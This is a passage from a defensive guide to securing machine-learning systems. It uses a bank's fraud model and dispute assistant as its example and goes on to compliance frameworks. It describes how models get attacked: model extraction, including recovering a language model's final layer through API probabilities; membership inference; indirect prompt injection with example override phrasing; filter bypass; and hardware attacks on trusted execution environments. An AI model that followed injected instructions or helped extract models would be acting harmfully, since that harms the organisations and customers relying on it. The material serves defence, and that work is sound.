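| Merchant abroad | 0.076 | −2.5 | The weight for "abroad" is 1.5 |
| Middle of the night | 0.119 | −2.0 | The weight for "night" is 2.0 |
| New merchant | 0.100 | −2.2 | The weight for "new merchant" is 1.8 |

If the bank returned only "approve" or "refuse", the shop could not work out the weights this way. But by trying all eight combinations, it would learn that the model refuses only payments with all three features, which is enough for a fraudster to avoid being refused.

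*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, lists three common measures of a copied model: its accuracy on test data, its fidelity (how often it agrees with the original) and the number of queries used to make it. An accurate copy can still disagree with the original on many individual cases. The review also finds that explanations make copying easier. If the bank tells a shop that a blocked payment would have passed in the morning, the shop learns where the boundary lies between payments the model passes and those it blocks.

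Real fraud models take far more than four queries to copy. Many are collections of decision trees, which sort payments through a series of yes-or-no questions. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a study of attacks on such models, found that copying became significantly more accurate and efficient when the service returned confidence values along with its answers. The bank should therefore give shops a decision or a rough risk band unless they need the exact score.

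Large language models can leak part of their weights in a similar way. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table of weights to score every word or word piece it knows. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores from many queries follow a pattern that reveals the list's length and information about the table. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used the probabilities returned by OpenAI's API to recover this table, the model's final layer, from production models for less than $20. They estimated that recovering it from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. This layer is only a small part of a model, so the researchers could not run copies of the models they had attacked.

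A thief who wants a working substitute can instead train a cheaper model on the original's answers. Patel and colleagues mention the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model partly by training it on answers from OpenAI's models.

### Membership inference and misleading inputs

Models are often more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record sends it to the model and checks whether the score is unusually confident, for instance by comparing it with scores from models trained without that record. An attack on the fraud model might reveal only that the person is a customer of the bank, but an attack on a model trained on patients of an addiction clinic would reveal that the person was a patient there, which is much more private. Rounding the scores and limiting requests make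 the attack harder but don't rule it out.

Fraudsters can also vary a payment until the model approves it, as the previous section described. In live service, the bank can see the failed attempts. Nine refusals followed by an approval just below a certain amount are suspicious even if each payment looks ordinary, so the bank should count attempts by card, device and shop as well as score each payment.

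### Prompt injection and the filters against it

A language model receives its instructions and the data it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that appear in the data. For example, a customer could write in the dispute form that the assistant should treat the case as already won. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email attachment.

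A common defence is a separate classifier, or filter, that reads each text before the model does and blocks suspected attacks. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven such filters in *PIDS-Bench*, three they trained themselves and four off-the-shelf. They measured both the attacks each filter missed and the harmless texts it blocked. The main test set had 3,918 texts, about half of them attacks. Another set contained only harmless texts about subjects such as security or system instructions, including 872 from public collections.

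The best filter they trained had an F1 score of 0.988. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. The filter blocked only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts but 31% of the 872 texts. None of the filters they trained, at any alarm threshold, kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking at most 10% of the 872.

The off-the-shelf filters did worse at detecting attacks. The last column covers the 872 texts and another 600 that the researchers wrote to be especially difficult.

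| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless security-related texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| ProtectAI | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.9% | 15.2% |

Llama Guard and PromptGuard have broader purposes than catching prompt injection, which partly explains their low scores. The bank would see fewer false alarms than the last column suggests, because most customers write about missing parcels. But a customer who writes "please ignore my earlier message" might well set off a filter.

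High scores can also reflect the choice of test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts. One classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. The figure fell to 91.2% when Fomin tested on a dataset left out of training, because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets.

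Neither study tested attacks adapted to the filter. Fomin cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks and got past twelve recent defences.

### The controls on a request's path

Suppose the bank expands its letter-drafting program into an assistant that can look up payments and save draft letters. A customer's message and the model's reply pass through several controls.

The first is authentication. The customer logs in, and a shop that buys fraud scores presents its own key, so the bank can trace requests to a person or company and cut off their access.

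The next defence is a daily quota on queries, which slows down anyone trying to copy the model. If copying the fraud model takes 100,000 queries and each shop may send 1,000 a day, a thief with one shop needs 100 days, but a thief who registers 50 shops needs only two. The bank should therefore check new shops before giving them access and look for groups of accounts that send similar requests. Nightly retraining also helps a little, because the model changes slightly each night while the thief is copying it.

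Input checks reject impossible values and overlong text, and the prompt-injection filter runs at the same stage. At the bank, a suspicious dispute should go to a staff member, because the customer may have done nothing wrong.

Permissions matter most once the model can use other programs. For example, if an assistant has a tool for issuing refunds and a filter catches 95% of injected instructions, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one past the filter. Without the refund tool, none of those attempts can produce a refund. The attacker controls the text that the filter evaluates, but a permission check depends only on the requested action and the identity behind it, which rewording the message doesn't change.

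The lookup tool should likewise take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any account number the model supplies. An injected instruction can then retrieve only the customer's own payments. If the bank does want automatic refunds, it can cap them at a small amount and require staff approval for the rest.

Howe demonstrated an assistant that matched patients to clinical trials and was not supposed to change patient records. When Howe asked it to alter a value in the database, a commercial guardrail blocked the request because Howe had configured it to restrict that topic and related keywords. Read-only database access would have prevented the change even if someone had found wording that the guardrail missed.

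Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't prevent misuse of the ones it keeps. It could still draft a letter promising a refund, so output checks scan for such promises, other customers' details and links to unknown websites. Staff should read any letter that commits the bank to something.

The bank logs who sent each request, which model version answered, the filter results and which tools the model used. OpenSSF recommends dashboards that also show usage, errors and model performance. The logs will contain customers' messages and payment details, so they need their own access rules and a deletion date.

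### Confidential computing

These controls restrict what people can do through the service, but they don't protect the model from someone who controls the machine it runs on. The bank can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but ordinary processors need them unencrypted in memory, where a cloud administrator with enough rights could read them.

Confidential computing keeps data and weights encrypted in memory while a program uses them. The processor decrypts them only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The main versions for cloud servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA has a similar mode for its graphics processors.

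Before the bank sends its model to such a machine, it uses remote attestation to check what is running there:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software that it loads.
2. The processor signs this hash with a key that the bank can trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The bank checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. If both are right, the bank releases the key that decrypts the weights.

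Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular version of the software with its protections switched on. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws or that the model's training data was trustworthy. OpenSSF also suggests using attestation for a model's release tests. A team runs the tests inside a protected area and gets a signed record of the model, the test data and the score, so nobody can report a better score than the model achieved.

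The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the set-up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on a server with eight B200 graphics processors, with and without the protection. Well-configured models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Training on all eight processors was 10% to 13% slower.

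Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending instructions to the graphics processor one at a time, because each took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, this made the model 2.4 times slower, but bundling the instructions into one submission cut the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is small. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

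### Attacks on the hardware since 2025

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection with a device they built for less than $1,000. The device sits between the processor and the memory and records the traffic. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. The researchers matched repeated patterns to work out a secret attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. The key let them sign false reports that any machine was protected. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack came weeks after two others.

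Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what these products are meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide mitigations.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer device that makes memory silently discard new data. The old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor reads it as current. The attack affects both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and on TDX it can forge attestation reports. The device runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

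Other attacks from 2026 need only control of the server's software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a way to stop an AMD machine from setting up some of its memory protections, after which the software that manages virtual machines can read and change their contents. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data left in an AMD processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting, with software alone, the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan chips derive their attestation keys. These attacks are more worrying for the bank because a rogue administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, could carry them out without entering the building.

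The way programs use attestation also has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer can check a genuine server and still send encrypted data to a different, compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

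Some users of these systems have responded by checking that a machine is in a known data centre or by accepting only specific processors. Both measures require trusting whoever runs the building, and confidential computing was supposed to reduce the need for that trust. The bank can reasonably use confidential computing as an extra barrier at a provider it already trusts, but relying on it at an unknown provider that offers cheap graphics processors would be unwise.

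Confidential computing also doesn't stop the dishonest shop, because the protected model still answers queries. *TrEEStealer* describes attacks that copy decision trees from inside a protected area by observing traces the running program leaves in the hardware.

### Measuring drift

Monitoring can reveal attacks that pass every check on individual requests. The bank must wait weeks for the labels it needs to measure accuracy, but it can compare today's inputs and scores with normal ones immediately.

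A common measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides payments into groups, or bins, and records the share in each during a normal period (expected) and now (actual). The index is

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected).

Every bin adds zero or more, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the bank divides payments by amount.

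| Amount | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| $50 to $500 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over $500 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.063, below the common alarm level of 0.1, so at a million payments a day, 100,000 extra payments over $500 would not set off the alarm.

A targeted attack shifts the data much less. In the gift-card attack from the section on training data, 300 extra purchases a night raised the count for one suspicious pattern from 200 to 500. If the bank puts that pattern in one bin and all other payments in another, the PSI is about 0.0003. Even if the bank measures only the day's 10,000 gift-card sales, the PSI is just 0.026.

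Simply counting the purchases works better here. If the normal count varied only by chance, it would stay within about 40 of its average nearly every day, so a jump to 500 would stand out. Real sales vary more than that, especially around holidays, and attackers who build up slowly could still go unnoticed. The bank has to use its threat model to choose which patterns to count.

As with the clean reference set, the bank needs to compare each day with a fixed period as well as with the day before. If the shift in the table were spread evenly over ten days and the bank compared each day only with the one before, the daily PSI would stay below 0.001. The bank should also treat a high PSI as a reason to investigate rather than retrain automatically, because a poisoning attack depends on the model being trained on the attacker's payments.

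### What practitioners monitor

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom said they monitored their live systems. Of all respondents, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback.

Finding and fixing a problem took 40% of respondents from three days to more than a week. Only 16% did it in less than a day. For the bank, a week's delay would mean seven more nights of approved gift-card purchases and seven more batches of false labels.

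About a third of the respondents described their difficulties with monitoring. They most often mentioned the extra work, including false alarms that wear staff down, followed by the difficulty of setting up tools and choosing alarm levels. Security and privacy violations made up 11% of the problems they reported in live systems, compared with 38% for poor model performance and 25% for slow responses. Attacks may be under-reported, though, because a successful one can look like ordinary poor performance.

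The 77% figure may be too high for the industry as a whole. Naveed and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and people who monitor their models may be more willing to answer questions about monitoring. Naveed and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most live models had no monitoring.

### Responding to a compromised model service

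Suppose an alarm shows someone using the release job's credentials from an unfamiliar address. The intruder has downloaded every model in the registry and put an old version of the fraud model into service.

The team first isolates the affected machines by cutting their network connections, but leaves them switched on to preserve the evidence in memory. Card payments cannot wait, so the bank scores them with hand-written rules until it can start a clean copy of the service in a separate cloud account. The team also pauses nightly retraining at once, because tonight's job might otherwise train on frauds that the wrong model approved.

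Next, the team revokes the release job's credentials and replaces every other key that the intruder could have reached from there, including the key for the vendor's language model. If the team did this before isolating the machine, an intruder still on it could steal the new keys. Meanwhile, someone copies the memory, disks and cloud logs to storage that none of the affected programs can write to. The logs should show how the intruder got the credentials. If a flaw in a tool such as MLflow exposed them, an intruder could steal the new ones the same way until the bank fixes the flaw.

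To roll back the model, the bank's team has to establish when the intrusion began and choose a version approved before then. A valid signature is not enough to identify such a version, because the intruder's old version had one too.

The team checks the training data last, but the bank should not restart retraining until this check is complete. The team compares the training table files with their stored hashes and reviews the labels created while the wrong model was in service. If it finds false labels, it follows the recovery steps in the section on training data.

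The bank cannot get the stolen models back. It can retrain with different features and watch for payments that seem designed to score just below the refusal threshold, but the thief can go on studying the copies in private. The bank should also practise the whole procedure beforehand, especially starting the replacement service, because a team that first tries this during an incident is likely to find that a password or permission is missing.

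### Whether to pay for runtime protection first

Howe argues for paying for runtime protection first because it is easy to add, often by calling an outside service or installing a Python package. Howe also argues that attacks on language models change too quickly for a product team to follow, and that a vendor with its own researchers can track them for many customers at once.

A runtime filter cannot repair a poisoned dataset or take back a stolen credential. A filter might have stopped the Slack leak described in the first section. It would not have stopped attackers from taking cloud credentials through MLflow, and it would have let the gift-card payments through because each one looked ordinary. Patel and colleagues describe another such case, in which a misconfiguration exposed credentials for the code repositories of the facial recognition company Clearview AI without anyone having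 to send a request to a model.

Filters are quick to install, but Shire and Kim's results suggest that an off-the-shelf product may miss many attacks or block many honest customers. Someone then has to adjust it and handle complaints, which adds to the cost.

Restricting access can be as quick and cheap as adding a filter. Removing the assistant's refund tool or requiring a login on MLflow may take an afternoon and need no new product. A small company that builds a chatbot on a vendor's model and trains nothing itself should start with these restrictions and can reasonably buy a filter next. The bank should still secure its pipeline first, starting with the credentials and labels behind the fraud model, and add a filter to the dispute assistant before customers can use it.

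## Showing auditors, customers and regulators that controls work

The online shops that buy fraud scores from the bank cannot inspect its cloud account or read its logs, so they want some proof that it protects its systems before they send it their customers' payment details. Regulators and the bank's own directors want proof too. They all ask about controls, which are technical or procedural safeguards that someone can test. "The scoring service refuses any model without a valid signature" is a control, unlike "We take model security seriously," because an auditor can look for a day on which the service loaded an unsigned model.

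### Laws, standards, frameworks and assurance reports

Lawmakers, standards bodies, government agencies and industry groups publish lists of controls for AI. The lists differ in who checks the work and what the machine-learning team has to hand over.

| Type | Why the bank would follow it | What the team produces | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the EU AI Act | It has no choice | Technical documents, test results, logs | Often the bank itself, with regulators able to investigate |
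| Certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Customers or managers want a certificate | Policies, risk assessments, records that staff follow them | An independent certification body |
| Voluntary framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | It is useful, or a contract mentions it | Whatever the bank decides to record | Nobody, unless the bank asks someone |
| Customer assurance report, such as SOC 2 | Business customers ask for it | Evidence that each control worked | An independent accounting firm |

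SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and is common among companies that sell software and cloud services. The company describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and list the failures they found. Customers can learn more from a Type 2 report than from a certificate, which usually fits on one page and lists no failures.

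The types can overlap. If a shop wrote NIST's voluntary framework into its contract with the bank, the bank would have to follow it.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished drafts

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, the source of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the first section, groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the fraud model, the bank might name an owner (govern), work out who a wrong refusal hurts (map), count the missed frauds and refused customers (measure), and decide what to change (manage). Organisations of any size can use the framework. NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a company's statement that it "follows the AI RMF" is weak evidence without records to support it.

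Two newer NIST projects deal with security. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which describes what a security programme should achieve, to AI. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects the profile to be familiar to organisations that already use the general framework and flexible enough for those with new programmes. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

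The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not changed its older documents, so a team looking for the guidance may have to search under both names.

The second project, a series of control overlays, is more detailed. NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 contains security and privacy controls for all computer systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter most for one kind of system and explains how to apply them there. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, the category that includes the fraud model. Its two examples are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applicants. In both, the organisation updates the model as it learns the real outcomes, much as the bank does with disputes. Under "least privilege",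 the outline calls for minimum access rights for services, models and pipelines as well as people.

The outline is for organisations that already have a security programme and the catalogue's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. A start-up without these would have to put them in place first. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a page last updated on 20 October, lists only a concept paper and the January outline. The bank can use the catalogue now, but there is no finished overlay for auditors to check it against.

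### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply for a certificate. Auditors read its documents, interview staff and look for records showing that people follow the procedures. They expect risk assessments, assessments of how each AI system affects people, and a list of the controls the organisation chose, with reasons for any it left out. They return every year to check again.

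The certificate covers the management system, so a bank can hold one and still have a poor fraud model. It shows that the bank has a process for noticing a poor model and acting on it. The certificate is also limited to its stated scope, so one that covers only the dispute assistant gives the shops no information about fraud scores.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix focuses more on engineering. The MLSecOps Podcast's *Unpacking the Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix* describes it as a set of technical controls against threats such as model poisoning, with guidance on implementing and auditing them. The first version, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 areas. Most of the areas come from the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, and one on model security is new. The overlap suits a company that already uses the cloud matrix to answer its customers'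 questions.

The Alliance also runs a public registry, STAR, with a programme for AI. At the first level, a provider publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix, and at the second it also needs certification by an outside body. A shop that finds the bank in the registry should check which level the bank has reached.

### What ETSI requires and what it only recommends

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard for anyone who develops or runs AI systems, except academics whose systems will never go into use. It builds on security guidelines from the British and American cyber agencies and on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards organisations voted to approve it and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt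 it as a national standard.

The standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, divided into 72 provisions. Of these, 49 contain a requirement, which ETSI marks with "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations, marked with "should".

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for poisoning, drift and break-ins |
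| Testing | Test the system's security before release | Use independent testers |
| Suppliers | Assess an outside provider before working with it | Make sure that the provider follows the standard |
| Recovery | Write and test a recovery plan | Make sure that the team can restore a known good state |
| Public training data | Document where it came from and how the team got it | Record the address and date of each source |

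A bank could therefore meet every requirement on logs without anyone reading them. Other requirements are stricter. A company that offers outsiders an API has to limit attacks through it, for instance by capping requests, and this would apply to the fraud scores the bank sells. Developers must also repeat their data checks when they revise a model through continuous learning, as the bank does every night.

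A companion document to the standard, TS 104 216, explains how to check a system against the provisions. The bank could do this check or hire someone to do it, since the standard itself does not require an outside assessor.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 15, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" for as long as they are in use.

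A provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The system must cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for further learning. The provider must also protect the system from outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes protection against data poisoning, altered pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

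These duties probably don't apply to the fraud model. Annex III, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 keep this exception, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. But William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that life and health insurers have no equivalent exception, so a model that sets their prices remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud.

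The bank's model for setting credit limits, by contrast, is likely to count as evaluating creditworthiness. As described in the section on training data, that model learned from the same payments as the fraud model. False labels on those payments could therefore cause a problem under Article 15 as well as a fraud problem.

The rule on feedback loops also applies to the credit model. If the model gives low limits to people who have recently moved house, they can't show that they could repay more, so the next model's training data will contain no evidence against the low limits. The bank could test for this by giving a small random group higher limits and measuring how many repay.

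"Robustness" can cause misunderstandings between lawyers and engineers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use the word for resistance to both accidental changes and deliberate attacks. Article 15 of the Act covers faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. A "robustness report" that covers only accidental changes, such as blurred scans and missing fields, would not address paragraph 5.

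*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists evidence that a provider could collect, including a record of accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Several items need only a yes or no, so a weak test would earn the same "yes" as a demanding one. The Act does not set a pass mark either. An introductory passage of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, adds that security measures should take account of the underlying computer infrastructure where appropriate. The bank's cloud roles and network rules therefore belong in the evidence too.

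### When Article 15 applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Guides that give the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 are out of date.

Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Nightly retraining alone would probably not count, because it changes the weights but not the design, though adding a new source of data might. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

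Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. ETSI's standard is useful preparation for Article 15 but does not give the bank this presumption.

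Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system before putting it into use, and the authorities can investigate later. A bank that wants an independent opinion on its credit model has to commission one itself.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the postponement, arguing that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". For Article 15, the criticism is fair in one respect, since companies got more time but the duty is as vague as before. The bank can still use the extra time to set up access rules, lineage records and attack tests, which take months and will be needed under almost any later standard.

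### Rules for the largest AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are aimed at developers of the most powerful general models and do not set rules for AI security more broadly. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's law goes furthest on outside checks by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

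A big bank may well earn more than $500 million, but a fraud model needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that goes into the models these laws cover. The laws affect the bank mainly as a customer, because it can read the framework its language-model vendor publishes.

The White House commitments on outside auditors are voluntary and narrower still. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready. Even a favorable audit would not cover how the bank connects a vendor's model to its customers' accounts.

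### Using the same evidence several times

A company that treated every framework as a separate project would collect the same evidence repeatedly. Most teams can avoid this with a control map, a table with a row for each of the company's own controls and a column for each framework. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.15*, a commercial compliance page, maps Article 15 to 34 controls in ten other frameworks. This shows how much the frameworks overlap, but two clauses on the same subject may require different things. For example, the bank can meet a requirement to keep logs without meeting a duty to detect poisoning, even though both involve logs. The map should therefore also record what each control leaves uncovered.

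Teams can also extend a programme they already have. Many companies hold a SOC 2 report or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. The bank could add the fraud labels, the training job and the model registry to the systems covered by either one. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, so one set of internal audits and management reviews can serve both. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) also recommends building on existing practices.

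Old procedures may not fit when they are extended to models. A typical change procedure requires a ticket and an approval for each new version of a program. The fraud model changes every night without a ticket, so under that procedure an auditor would find 365 unapproved changes a year. To avoid this, the bank has to document that people approve the pipeline and its limits, and that software approves each model within those limits.

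Much of the evidence can come from the pipeline. InfoQ's *Governing AI in the Cloud* recommends building governance into delivery pipelines through policy as code and access rules, so that it does not depend on manual work. Each run of the bank's release gate already produces test scores, the signer's identity and the policy version. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that logs of a model's inputs and predictions help auditors, especially in regulated industries. If the bank saves all this in storage that the machine-learning team cannot edit, staff do not have to gather evidence by hand before an audit.

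Automatic evidence collection can fail without anyone noticing. If the collector loses access to a cloud account, the compliance dashboard may keep showing last month's green tick. The bank should give each piece of evidence an expiry date and treat missing evidence as a failure, as it does in the release gate.

The bank has to ask suppliers for evidence about the parts it doesn't run. The vendor of the language model might provide a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a signed list of components. The bank should check whether the SOC 2 report covers the service it uses, which failures the auditors found, and which controls the vendor expects its customers to run. The bank has to run those controls itself, however good a cloud provider's report is.

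ETSI requires anyone who uses a released model to rerun evaluations on it rather than rely on documents alone. Anyone who chooses a poorly documented component has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. To evaluate the small language model that turns merchants' names into numbers, the bank could run it on a few hundred names whose correct grouping it knows.

### Howe's custom control for AI outputs

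Howe shows how a small company might add AI to a SOC 2 programme, which requires a risk assessment at least once a year. Howe added to the risk register the possibility that an AI application might damage the company's reputation with a harmful or off-topic answer. Howe then used Vanta, a compliance management product, to create a custom control for validating AI outputs and attach evidence that the company does this. The control appears in the company's trust centre, a web page where potential customers can see which controls the company passes.

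Howe presents this as a sales advantage, because a customer who finds the answer online may not send a 200-question security questionnaire. It also takes little work to add an AI risk to an existing programme this way. But a control in a trust centre is the company's own claim unless an auditor has tested it. The shop should ask whether the SOC 2 report includes the custom control.

The wording of a control also matters. A company could satisfy "the company validates AI outputs" by showing that a filter is switched on, but Shire and Kim found that some filters missed more than half of the attacks in their tests. The bank could instead write that its dispute assistant's output filter must catch at least 95% of a set of forbidden promises, and that the team reruns the test every month and after each model change. An auditor could then check whether the control failed in any month.

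### One control from rule to audit

For example, the bank writes its rule for putting models into service as follows: "The scoring service may load a fraud model only if the nightly training job signed it and the release job approved that version." The head of the machine-learning platform owns this control, the machine-learning engineer runs it, and the security engineer tests it.

Each morning, the software that checks the signature writes an entry like this one to a protected log:

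```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-18T05:02:11Z",
  "service": "card-fraud-scoring",
  "model_version": "2026-11-18",
  "manifest_hash": "4be1...",
  "signed_by": "nightly-training-job",
  "signature_valid": true,
  "approved_by_release_job": true,
  "policy_version": 14,
  "decision": "load"
}
```

The auditor reads the rule and the settings that enforce it, then asks for the log of every release in the past year. Suppose the log contains 361 entries. The auditor picks 25 at random, recomputes the hashes from the stored model files, verifies the signatures, checks that the release job had approved each version, and finds that all 25 pass.

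This sample would miss any model that avoided the check, because the check's log would not include it. The auditor therefore asks for a second list, taken from the Kubernetes cluster, of every time the cluster started a scoring program with a new model. Six of the 367 entries on that list have no match in the log.

Four of the six come from mornings when a certificate had expired and the head of the platform had switched the check off and recorded the decision, as the bank's procedure allows. The other two come from a data scientist who started a trial version of the service without the label that triggers the check, and nobody had noticed. A random sample of 25 from the longer list would have had only a 13% chance of including at least one of these two. A short script that compares the full lists finds both, and the bank can run it every day instead of once a year.

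The auditor also wants to see that the control blocks unsigned models. The bank can submit one as a test every day, as Mikhalev's cluster does, and keep the log of rejections.

After the bank fixes the label problem, it can use the same rule, log and comparison as evidence for several frameworks. The table uses the frameworks' own codes.

| Framework | Clause | What the control contributes | What it leaves uncovered |
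|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard | 5.2.1-2: track, authenticate and secure assets | Authenticates the fraud model | Datasets and prompts |
| ETSI standard | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Logs every release | Requests to the live model |
| NIST SP 800-53 | SI-07: integrity of software and information | Detects altered model files | Altered training data |
| NIST SP 800-53 | CM-05: access restrictions for change | Stops unapproved releases | Changes to the rule itself |
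| ISO/IEC 27001 | Annex A 8.32: change management | Shows that releases follow a procedure | Changes to the pipeline's code |
| SOC 2 | CC8.1: change management | Supplies a year of evidence for testing | Changes to the pipeline's code |
| EU AI Act | Article 15(5): resistance to attack | Blocks swapped models, if the credit model follows the same rule | Poisoned data, adversarial examples, leaks |

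The two SP 800-53 controls are on NIST's list for the predictive AI overlay, so this work should stay useful when NIST finishes the overlay. The control does not fully satisfy any of the seven clauses, so a consultant who colours all seven cells green would mislead the bank's directors, and possibly a regulator.

### The objection that compliance is paperwork

Many engineers think that compliance rewards documents more than security, and the signing control is a good argument for their view. In the gift-card attack, the poisoned model of night 8 came from the right training job and had a valid signature and a complete log entry. An auditor could test every release during the attack and find no failure, while the model approved stolen payments. Auditors can easily check whether a record exists, but they would need to understand fraud to judge whether the labels were true.

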